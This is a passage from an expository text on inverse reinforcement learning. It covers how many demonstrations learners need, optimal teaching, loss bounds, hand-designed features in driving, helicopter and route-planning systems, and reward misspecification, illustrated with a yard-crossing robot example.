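The order matches the experiment, in which IRL did better than square-by-square copying and knowing the rewarding regions helped further. The second row shows that a short list is not enough if it leaves out the expert's policy. The learner needs the transition probabilities to draw up the lists in the last two rows, so the reduction in demonstrations depends on planning as well as on features. Abbeel and Ng's learner needed only a few trajectories, probably because it had to earn nearly as much reward as the expert, while these counts are for a learner that must make the same moves.

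If the advantage comes from simplicity, it should disappear when every square has its own weight. Boularias and Chaib-Draa's results fit this prediction, since even their improved margin method failed on the grid with one feature per state.

Cloning can also have the advantage. Suppose the owner always passes the mud on its north side out of habit, although the south side is just as short. A cloner can learn this from a few crossings. The features "on grass", "in mud" and "next to a person" have the same totals on both sides, so the maximum-entropy model must give the two detours equal probability, whatever the weights. Its divergence from the owner's behaviour is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.69, however many crossings it is trained on. The robot would still earn as much reward as the owner on either side.

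## Why some demonstrations are worth more than others

Some demonstrations can be far more informative than others, but the counts so far are based on treating them as interchangeable samples of the expert's usual behaviour. A single choice in the right situation can rule out most of the remaining weights. Other demonstrations add nothing about a particular feature, however many there are. For example, a thousand crossings of a yard without mud give no information about the weight on mud.

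### What a single choice shows

Let g be the penalty for a grass square and m the penalty for a muddy one, so that the weights are −g and −m. Assume that the owner acts optimally and that there is no discounting. Suppose the owner can finish a crossing over either four grass squares or one grass square and one muddy one, and chooses the all-grass route. Then 4g ≤ g + m, so m ≥ 3g. Elsewhere in the yard, the owner crosses one muddy square instead of five grass squares, so m ≤ 5g. The penalty for mud is therefore between three and five times the penalty for grass. The weights used earlier, −0.1 and −0.5, fit both choices, although they make the second a tie.

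Repeating either crossing doesn't narrow the range, because it produces the same inequality. A choice the learner can already predict, such as one muddy square against ten grass squares, doesn't narrow it either. A choice between one muddy square and four grass squares halves the range, whichever option the demonstrator takes. Five choices that each halve the range would reduce its width from 2 to about 0.06.

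This reasoning holds only if the expert never makes mistakes. With a maximum-entropy expert, repeated crossings do help, because they show how often the expert takes each path.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form for linear rewards. If the expert takes action a in state s, then for every alternative b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

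where μ(s, a) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals if the agent starts with a and then behaves like the expert. This is Ng and Russell's test with one unknown per feature instead of one per state. Each inequality cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin and discards one side.

In their example, a grid has two rows of three cells, with the goal in the top left corner and a grey cell between it and the top right corner. All other cells are white, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An expert who starts in the top right corner walks around the grey cell. That one path shows that white cells are not rewarding and that the penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white. The complete policy would show nothing more. A path from a less useful starting cell shows only that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white.

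### Choosing demonstrations for a learner

A teacher who knows the weights can look for the most informative paths. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) describes a program that does this by estimating the volume of weights still consistent with the demonstrations. The program draws random weight vectors from a box and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. It then tries the optimal path from each possible starting square and adds the path that leaves the fewest vectors. By a standard result on greedy selection, the chosen paths remove at least 63 per cent of the volume that the best set of the same size could remove.

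They tested the program on two maps, each with three features and two tasks. On the first map, the learner had to learn the relative costs of dark and light grey terrain. One demonstration was enough, and it started where the short and long routes to the goal were almost equally good. The second map had two goals, and the best paths started near the point where the expert switches from one goal to the other. With random starting squares, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on the first map, and about 8 times as many on the second. Every path was optimal in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from the choice of paths.

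People rarely choose such paths without help. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 online workers to each teach one of the four tasks, using software that drew the optimal path from any square they clicked. Of the 40 who received no advice, five chose an optimal set. The other 40 read that a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. The advice reduced the learner's average uncertainty on all four tasks. With ten people per group, the reduction was statistically significant on only one task, and the paper identifies a different task in its text than in its table.

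Brown and Niekum point out that a small volume does not guarantee a good policy, and that the volume can reach zero too early. Suppose the straight path and the detour are equally good, and the owner demonstrates both. The two inequalities fix the weight on mud at an exact multiple of the weight on grass. The remaining weights form a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the program stops, even though the demonstrations may not have constrained the weight on "next to a person" at all.

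Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works with the inequalities directly:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and the feature totals that follow each action.
2. List every inequality that this policy implies.
3. Use linear programming to delete the redundant ones. If the list contains g ≥ 0 and m ≥ 3g, for example, it does not need m ≥ 2g.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from each starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies.
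5. Pick the candidate that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeat until none are missing.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single move from one square.

| Method | Moves shown | States where the learner then acted wrongly | Time to choose the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
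| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random moves by the expert | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

With about the same number of moves, random selection left the learner wrong in 15 times as many states as SCOT did. The experiment does not show how many random moves would close that gap.

According to Brown and Niekum, SCOT approximates the smallest possible set to within a factor of 1 − 1/e. But that factor usually describes how much a fixed number of picks can cover in a set-cover problem, and covering everything can take more picks. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that, for a cloning learner, finding the smallest teaching set is as hard as set cover and greedy selection stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. This factor is small when each demonstration is a single move. If each square allows four moves,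 one demonstration supplies at most three inequalities. The standard greedy bound is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, so SCOT's 17 moves would be at most 1.83 times the minimum.

A learner cannot run SCOT, because SCOT needs the weights that the learner is trying to find. Brown and Niekum used it as a benchmark for active learning, in which the learner chooses states and asks to see what the expert does from them. On 100 random grids with ten features, asking about the states where the expert's action was most uncertain ultimately did no better than asking at random. Asking about the states where the learner's current choice could lose the most under a plausible reward performed nearly as well as SCOT.

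A learner can also benefit from knowing that its demonstrations were chosen to teach it. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each reward given the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum modified it to favour rewards under which the demonstrations look well chosen as well as optimal. If an owner who is teaching the robot never shows a path that keeps away from the neighbour, the robot can infer that the neighbour probably doesn't matter. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer of SCOT's demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL. The same inference could mislead the robot if its owner was just crossing the yard as usual rather than teaching.

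### Bounding the loss after a few demonstrations

From the first choice alone, a robot can infer only that m ≥ 3g, so the penalty for mud could be 3 or 300 times the penalty for grass. Before deploying the robot, its owner may want to know how much reward it could still lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this by drawing many reward functions from the distribution that Bayesian IRL produces. For each one, they compute how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy. Their bound is the 95th percentile of these shortfalls, raised slightly to allow for the limited number of draws.

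The experiment used 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight types of terrain, γ = 0.9 and demonstrations of 100 steps. Thirty per cent of moves went sideways. The robot's policy came from Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and the table compares the Bayesian bound with one derived from Syed and Schapire's formula.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound on the loss | Bound from Syed and Schapire's formula |
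|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The absolute values of the weights sum to 1 in these grids, so no policy can lose more than 10. With nine demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's formula gives a bound above 10, which is too high to be useful. It takes about 200 demonstrations to bring the formula's bound down to 10, and 23,146 to match the Bayesian bound from a single demonstration. The true loss was below the Bayesian bound in 98 per cent of the trials.

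The Bayesian bound is tighter partly because it only has to cover most of the weights that are plausible under a prior, while Syed and Schapire's formula covers the worst possible weights. The prior suited the test well because it was uniform and the true weights were drawn at random. The designer also has to specify how reliable the expert is. When the expert moved at random one time in five but the program was set for a nearly perfect expert, the bound was often lower than the true loss.

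The Bayesian method also uses individual choices, which are lost in averages. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of a driver who changed lanes at random and never hit another car. They used the recording to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, another stayed on the road but ignored the traffic, and the third tried to hit other cars. The Bayesian bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, in the correct order. A bound based on the largest gap in feature averages was 5.51 for the safe policy, which ranked it worst of the three. Collisions are rare, so they affect the averages less than the choice of lane does.

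### Counting the surprises

An owner who keeps a robot for years may care about how often it needs correcting. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies a robot that faces a series of tasks. The robot knows the reward specific to each task, such as a bonus for fetching the wheelbarrow, but not the owner's general preferences, such as a dislike of mud, which apply to every task. It proposes a policy for each task. If that policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, it surprises the owner, who then demonstrates the best policy.

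If the robot can design the tasks, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every reward to within ε, regardless of the number of states. It uses a binary search. In each state, the owner can stay or leave for a reference state worth 0, and the robot adds a bonus or penalty for staying. If the owner stays for a bonus of 0.5 but leaves when it drops to 0.25, the state is worth between −0.5 and −0.25. Each task tests all the states at once, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find them all to within 0.01. But one demonstration here means the owner's behaviour from every starting state. In the yard, that would take 99 recordings per task, or 693 in total.

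If the robot has no say in the tasks, it can keep track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of weights, that contains the true weights. It acts as if the weights at the centre were correct. Every surprise gives an inequality that rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot then finds the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown weights, this divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). The process never eliminates weights very close to the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of surprises is at most

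2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

even if an adversary chooses the tasks. Suppose the owner tolerates a discounted average loss of 0.1 per step. If every square in the yard has its own reward, the formula allows about 119,000 surprises. With three features, scaled as the theorem requires, it allows 128. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm causes a number of surprises of order d log(1/ε), so some growth with d is unavoidable.

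Surprises can stop even though the robot has not found the weights. If every task is the same crossing, one demonstration prevents all further surprises, and the robot learns nothing more about what the owner wants.

When the owner provides single recordings instead of complete behaviour, the bound rises to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The owner also has to start each recording in the state where the robot went wrong, because a new crossing from the gate might never reach that state.

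### Choosing the environment

Some preferences only become visible when the environment changes. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner choose each new environment in which the expert demonstrates the task. In their maze example, the learner located all the goals and most of the lava squares that the expert avoided. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations.

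The method assumes a linear reward with known features, a maximum-entropy expert whose level of randomness is known, and a fixed list of environments. The learner first goes through the list in turn until its estimate of the reward weights is reliable, then picks the environment with the largest information gain. To calculate this gain, it works out how strongly a small change in the weights would affect the expert's behaviour in each environment, and compares this with what earlier demonstrations have covered. If the owner of a yard dislikes walking on mud about four times as much as walking on grass, a yard with a ten-square detour around one muddy square tells the learner little about the weights, because the owner will nearly always walk through the mud. A four-square detour is much more informative, because the owner could plausibly take either route.

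With N demonstrations in total, the loss in the worst of the listed environments is at most of order

d⋆ · d_U/N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the listed environments can jointly reveal. The factor d⋆ also grows with d_U, and is larger when chance events make the demonstrations noisier. The guarantee requires that the warm-up use at most half of the demonstrations and that the learner not collect too many in one round.

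The length of the list affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the list, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. With 100 environments and d_U = 3, that bound is about 33 times as high, though the actual loss may be much lower. An environment outside the list can also have a loss that more demonstrations never remove, because some weights matter there but have no effect in any listed environment.

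Villin and colleagues tested the method on random decision processes with 20 states and five actions. The learner collected 100 demonstrations from ten environments, and the table gives its worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. They used two sets of ten environments: one in which all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and one in which they differed unevenly, so that some were nearly redundant.

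| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when some were more alike than others, because going through them in turn uses demonstrations on redundant ones. A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a cloned policy in both sets. A learned reward is therefore not always better than a cloned policy in new environments, and the learner may first have to see the expert under varied conditions. The features in these tests only identified each state and action, so the reduction in demonstrations came from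 the choice of environments, not from a short list of features.

In a second test, the learner chose among 100 mazes of 49 squares each. Without a warm-up, it reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did after 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, and the warm-up's required length depends on the unknown weights, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. The learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

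### When nobody can choose

SCOT needs the true weights as input, and a person who could state them could also give them to the robot directly. Apart from benchmarking, SCOT is therefore mainly useful for a machine that has to show people its goal. Human teachers have to rely on intuition and also know which features the learner can use.

Choosing environments makes sense when they are easy to change and the expert's time is expensive. Villin and colleagues mention robotics labs, which can vary the mass or friction of objects, and driving simulators, which can vary road conditions. An economist working with last year's trading records can't change the environment, and neither can a car maker that relies on its customers' ordinary driving.

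Even when a teacher is available, some methods cannot use selected demonstrations properly. Abbeel and Ng's bound assumes independent samples of the expert's normal behaviour. If the owner walks through mud more often than usual to show how long a detour is worth taking, a robot that matches the averages in the demonstrations will also walk through mud too often. Methods based on inequalities or on the likelihood of individual actions avoid this problem.

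With ordinary recordings, the learner has to wait for informative situations to come up. Suppose one crossing in a hundred starts where two paths are almost equally good. A teacher could show such a crossing first, but a learner without a teacher needs 299 random recordings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

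## Hand-designed features in driving, flight and route planning

Theorems about features assume that the list of features already exists. Several early IRL methods used weighted sums of hand-selected features, as Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) point out in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Four systems, published between 2004 and 2023, show what writing such a list involves. None of the papers compares the full system with a version without hand-designed features, so they give only indirect evidence of how many demonstrations the features saved.

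### Five driving styles from two minutes each

Abbeel and Ng followed their grid experiment with a simulated three-lane highway. The car travels at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. Its five actions are to steer into one of the three lanes or to drive beside the road, on the left or the right.

The reward depends on 15 features. Five record the car's position, one for each lane and one for each side of the road. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 means a collision. The car's speed is constant, so it needs no feature. Lane changes have no feature either, although Abbeel and Ng list frequent lane changes among the things drivers try to avoid.

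One person drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The simulator runs at ten steps per second, so each style has one recording of 1,200 samples. The table shows the share of time that the driver and the learned policy each spent in a collision and in the right lane.

| Style | In collision, driver | In collision, learned | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
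| 2. Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| 3. Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| 4. Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| 5. Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The driver spent 6 per cent of the time in collisions in both style 4 and style 5, on purpose in style 4 and out of indifference in style 5. The learned weights reflect this difference. The weight on collisions was 0.108 in style 4, higher than the weight on any lane, but 0.009 in style 5, where the middle lane had a weight of 0.81. Abbeel and Ng report that the weights generally make intuitive sense.

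With 15 features, Abbeel and Ng's sample bound gives about 19,000 recordings for a tolerance of one tenth of the maximum reward. A single two-minute recording worked here, probably because the car meets many slower cars in that time, so the feature averages start to settle. But Abbeel and Ng judged success by eye. For each style, they looked through the policies from all the rounds and picked one, with no true reward to score it against. The policy they accepted for hitting cars spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47 per cent.

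Abbeel and Ng did not try a copying method or a shorter list of features in the simulator, so the result doesn't show how much the features helped. Their method also needed a model of the traffic to plan with. For this they used a simplified version of the simulator with a finite number of states, but they don't report how many.

### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) tried the approach on a real radio-controlled helicopter weighing about six kilograms. The helicopter's state consists of its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, each in three dimensions. Dividing each of these twelve continuous quantities into just ten steps would give a trillion states.

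The reward had 24 features. Some measured the squared departure from a hand-specified target trajectory. The others measured the squared control inputs, the change in those inputs between consecutive time steps, and the accumulated error.

The designers added some of these features after the helicopter flew badly. The first controllers switched rapidly between high and low inputs, so the designers penalised changes in the inputs. This worked for the funnel, a manoeuvre in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. But flips and rolls need sudden changes, so for those the designers first computed the best inputs for a flight without disturbances, then penalised only departures from them.

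Wind and modelling errors also kept the helicopter persistently off target, so the designers included accumulated error as a feature. Without accumulated heading error, the funnel's heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. With it, the typical error was 15 degrees. Accumulated position error brought no benefit, and a larger weight on it often made the controllers unstable. These comparisons isolate single features, but they measure how well the helicopter flew, not how many demonstrations it needed. Accumulated heading error belongs in the reward because the controller flies better with it, although a pilot presumably has no preference about accumulated error as such.

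To set the 24 weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Many of the weights it produced along the way were unsafe to fly. In the yard example, the first round of the projection method produced a robot that never left the grass. That is harmless in simulation, but a comparable round might destroy a real helicopter. They therefore chose the weights by hand, comparing each controller's flight with the pilot's and raising or lowering the weights of the features that differed most. After about an hour of these adjustments for the flip, the controller could repeat it indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, so they raised the penalty for changing the inputs.

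The helicopter flew twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. This result supports the choice of features and the use of demonstrations to guide tuning, but it does not show that IRL could find the weights on its own.

The target trajectories were also hard to write by hand. In a tic-toc, the helicopter swings quickly back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. The designers repeatedly tried to write a trajectory for it and failed, because pitch, thrust and motion depend on each other in complicated ways. Abbeel, Coates and Ng instead learned the trajectory from the demonstrations (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010).

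Their pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they typically kept the best five recordings. The method treats each recording as a noisy copy of one intended trajectory. It alternates between lining the recordings up in time and estimating the trajectory that best explains all of them, given how the helicopter moves. It also allows for a slow drift in the pilot's position. A plain average of the recordings would not work, because the pilot flies at a slightly different pace each time and the averaged path may be physically impossible.

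Learning the trajectory still required some hand-written knowledge. The designers specified that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and in a vertical plane during loops. The reward penalised departures from the learned trajectory, and a fairly wide range of weights worked. Abbeel and colleagues think this is because the helicopter could very nearly fly that trajectory. With hand-written trajectories, they often couldn't choose the weights so freely. Much of that earlier difficulty may therefore have arisen because the helicopter couldn't fly the hand-written trajectories.

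The helicopter flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. In rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres under the earlier method. However, the new system also used a more accurate model of the helicopter's motion, built from the aligned recordings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the learned trajectory. The model clearly mattered, because the typical position error fell from 3.29 metres in the first full airshow to 1.75 metres after the designers added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model.

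### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Route planning suits hand-designed features better, because map databases already describe every road. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the maximum-entropy model to the roads around Pittsburgh. Each road segment was a state, which gave more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

The researchers collected twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Fitting the data to the map produced about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, and used a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, for training. To cover every road segment once, these trips would have needed an average of at least 160 segments each that no other trip used.

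The model could be trained on so few trips because it had only 22 features. They describe each road's type, speed and number of lanes, and the kind of turn at each junction, from straight ahead to hard left. A route's features are the miles it covers on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. The model also has a fitted, fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads.

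Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on 7,403 other trips, giving each model the start and destination. The first row of the table is for the fastest route, calculated from the speed of each road. In the action-based model, drivers choose each turn according to the best route available after it.

| Method | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
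| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last three rows differ in their learning algorithm, and the paper includes no version with fewer features. The fastest route comes closest, since it uses only speed. It did worse than every learned model, but it also had no learned weights, so the gap combines the benefits of the other features and of learning from drivers.

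*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) explains the reasoning behind its features. The model learns how much drivers dislike each kind of road, so it can assign a cost to a street that none of the 25 drivers ever used. If a road becomes congested, its cost rises and other routes become more likely, but the costs of other roads don't change. A model that predicted each turn directly would have to account for the destination and the conditions on all the roads ahead, and would need far more data.

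They also surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in the city. On one familiar trip, no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any conditions, and 15 of the 21 changed their route depending on the time of day or the weather. Nine disliked driving through unfamiliar areas and eight liked it, so a single weight for the whole group would be close to zero and would describe hardly any of them. The 22 features include neither the time nor the weather, and the 25 taxi drivers shared one set of weights, so the learned reward is an average over drivers and conditions.

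### Google Maps and one parameter per road connection

Fifteen years later, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) trained a route model on 110 million trips that people took during ordinary use of the app. The road network had 200 million states. As in the Pittsburgh study, a state is a road segment, and an action is a move to the next segment.

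People chose the features for this model too, including predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. Google also had an older hand-made formula, which added penalties to the travel time for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues received it as a finished formula and could not see all the features behind it.

They compared three kinds of reward:

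- The linear reward has about 3,900 weights in total, because each region of the world has its own set.
- A neural network combines the features in more complicated ways and has 144,000 parameters.
- The third kind has a separate parameter for every connection in the road graph, 360 million in all. These parameters don't use any description of the road. A penalty on their size keeps them near zero unless the trips support a correction.

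The table shows the share of trips in nine test cities where the recommended route exactly matched the driver's. The last four rows use the learning algorithm that did best overall.

| Reward | Cars | Mopeds and other two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and manual penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned linear weights | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
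| One parameter per connection | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and one parameter per connection | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the best model beat the manual formula by 7.6 percentage points. Learning linear weights accounted for 2.8 points and the neural network for another 0.7. The remaining 4.0 came from parameters that nobody had to design. On the worldwide network, the combined model raised exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent.

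The per-connection model still relied on hand-designed features, because Barnes and colleagues started every learned model from the manual formula and the per-connection parameters only had to correct it. The table does not include a model that learned all 360 million values from scratch, so it cannot show that the features were unnecessary. On its own, the per-connection version gave the drivers' actual routes a much lower probability than the linear one did, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7 compared with 3.9. Adding the neural network brought this down to 2.9. The number of exact matches matters more for recommending a single route, but predicting how traffic will divide between routes requires good probabilities.

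Separate parameters were possible only because there was so much data. An average car trip in the data covers about 100 segments, so 110 million trips would give roughly 11 billion visits, or about 30 for each parameter. If the Pittsburgh taxi trips were equally long, the 1,850 used for training would give about 0.6 visits per segment. Quiet roads get far fewer visits than average, so features probably still matter most there.

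Many of the largest corrections compensated for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The old formula sent drivers on a long detour, while the per-connection model learned a large positive correction for that segment. In Spokane, the model learned a large negative correction for a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Such corrections are useful for choosing routes but reveal little about what drivers want.

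The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of reward. Barnes and colleagues' method assumes that a driver weighs all possible routes for the next few moves and follows the single best route after that. With the combined reward, it matched 50.3 per cent of car trips, compared with 50.1 per cent for the maximum-entropy method. Its main advantage was that it trained 70 per cent faster when looking ten moves ahead. This is a considerable saving because the final worldwide model took 1.4 years of processor time on graphics chips.

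### The labour, and using the features again

The papers rarely report how long the human work took. The 2006 helicopter team spent about an hour choosing weights for the flip, and the 2010 team could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. Neither figure includes the time spent choosing the features, building the sensors or modelling the helicopter's motion. Ten flights by the pilot were probably a small part of the total work. These cases therefore do not show whether writing features took less effort than collecting more demonstrations would have.

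Expert work was still needed when data was plentiful, but part of it shifted from describing roads to deciding which trips were good examples. Barnes and colleagues relied on people with at least five years' experience curating route databases to clean the trips, removing those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. Even so, they expect that the model learned some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

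The case for hand-designed features is stronger when the same list of features serves many tasks. Abbeel and Ng used the same 15 features for careful driving and for deliberate crashes. The helicopter team reused the flip's weights unchanged for the roll. In the 2010 work, demonstrations of flips on the spot were enough to teach the chaos, which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, but this reused demonstrations as well as features.

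The manual penalties for Google Maps carried over less well. They raised the share of exact matches for cars by 2.4 percentage points but lowered it slightly for two-wheelers, although the average overlap with the riders' routes improved. Relearning the weights on two-wheeler trips, using the existing feature list, raised the share of exact matches by 4.7 percentage points.

In route planning, every destination is in effect a new task. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers have the same preferences wherever they are going, so they could use trips to thousands of destinations to estimate one set of weights. Barnes and colleagues point out that copying drivers' moves would instead require a table of moves for every destination. Their network has 200 million states, so this would take 200 million times as many entries as a table for one destination. With a learned reward, they can calculate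 the reward for each connection once, store it, and use an ordinary route-finding program to plan the routes.

Reusing a learned reward in a new place is harder. When Barnes and colleagues tried each region's model in other regions, it did worse than in its own, which they attribute to local preferences. A linear reward can at least be tried elsewhere, because roads everywhere have a length and a speed limit, while the 360 million per-connection parameters apply only to the roads they belong to. A road that opens after training has no correction of its own, so its reward comes entirely from its features.

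## What happens when the features leave something out

If drivers avoid a newly opened road for a reason that is not on the list of features, a route model will keep recommending the road. Sometimes the listed features cannot express what the expert wants, so even the best weights give a wrong reward. In other cases, the missing feature coincides with a listed one in every demonstration, so the learner gives the listed feature weight that belongs to the missing one, and the error stays hidden until the two differ. A designer can guard against both problems by listing more features, but irrelevant ones raise the number of demonstrations the learner needs.

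### A reward the features cannot express

Syed and Schapire measure how far a list of features falls short by its representation error,

ε_R = min over weights w of max over states s of |R*(s) − w · φ(s)|,

where R* is the true reward. This is the gap that remains in the worst-fitting state under the best possible weights.

The representation error can add as much as 2ε_R/(1 − γ) to the loss that their guarantee allows. The reward for each step can be off by ε_R, so the discounted total over an endless trajectory can be off by ε_R/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 covers the case in which the reward computed from the features is too high for the robot's behaviour and too low for the expert's. With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.05, the term is 10, and the largest possible total reward is 100.

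More demonstrations do not reduce this term, because they only make the averages of the listed features more precise. The term also increases the number of demonstrations needed. Like the error from short recordings, it uses up part of the tolerance ε, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of what is left. The table applies Syed and Schapire's formula to 64 features with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, ignoring the other sources of error.

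| Tolerated loss ε | Sufficient demonstrations, ε_R = 0 | Sufficient demonstrations, ε_R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 3,500 | about 14,000 |
| 13 | about 8,400 | about 157,000 |
| 11 | about 12,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 10 or less | 14,000 or more | no number is enough |

Abbeel and Ng describe the same effect as a graceful degradation, in which the robot's loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward. That is fair in that halving the representation error halves the bound on the extra loss, and the method does not collapse at some threshold. But their notation leaves out the constant, which by the argument above is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 for γ = 0.99. As a share of the largest possible total reward, the extra loss can reach 2ε_R at any discount factor, which is 10 per cent for an error of 0.05 and half for an error of 0.25.

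The representation error is measured at the worst state, so a single square can make it large. Suppose the two muddy squares in the yard are a freshly watered flower bed, which the owner walks around to spare the flowers. The robot has learned weights of −0.1 for grass, −0.5 for mud and −0.4 for a person. In summer, the bed dries out. Its squares are now neither grass nor mud, so every weighted sum of the three features gives them a reward of 0, while the owner still values them at −0.5. The representation error is 0.5, and with γ = 0.9 the extra term is 10, which is more than any two policies in this yard can differ by. The actual loss is only 0.38, because the robot values the straight path at −0.94 and the detour at −1.12, so it tramples the flowers and earns that much less than the owner would have.

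A large error in the reward can also be harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. In the earlier example with two squares, shaping changed the reward for one step by as much as 10, but every policy kept its rank.

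Skalse and Abate let their learner consider every possible reward function, so their robustness results cover wrong models of how the expert acts, not short lists of features. But their theorem implies a test for such a list. A learner can recover the true ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the listed features differs from the true reward by no more than those three changes. No weighted sum does this in the dry yard, because the robot would go around the bed only if it gained reward from walking on grass, and then it would never leave the grass.

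### Teaching risk

Representation error depends on the worst state, even if nobody ever goes there. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, instead start from what the learner cannot see. The teacher's reward is w* · φ(s), with the weights scaled so that the vector w* has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may simply drop some of the features. They define the teaching risk as

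ρ = max of w* · v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Here v is a change in the feature totals that the learner cannot see, and ρ is the most that such a change of length 1 can matter to the teacher. If A only drops features, ρ is the length of the part of w* for those features. With the owner's original weights, ρ is 0.77 for a robot that cannot detect mud, 0.62 for one that cannot detect people, and 0.15 for one that cannot detect grass.

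Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as it can see them. The true totals of learner and teacher then differ by less than

ε/σ + ρ · D,

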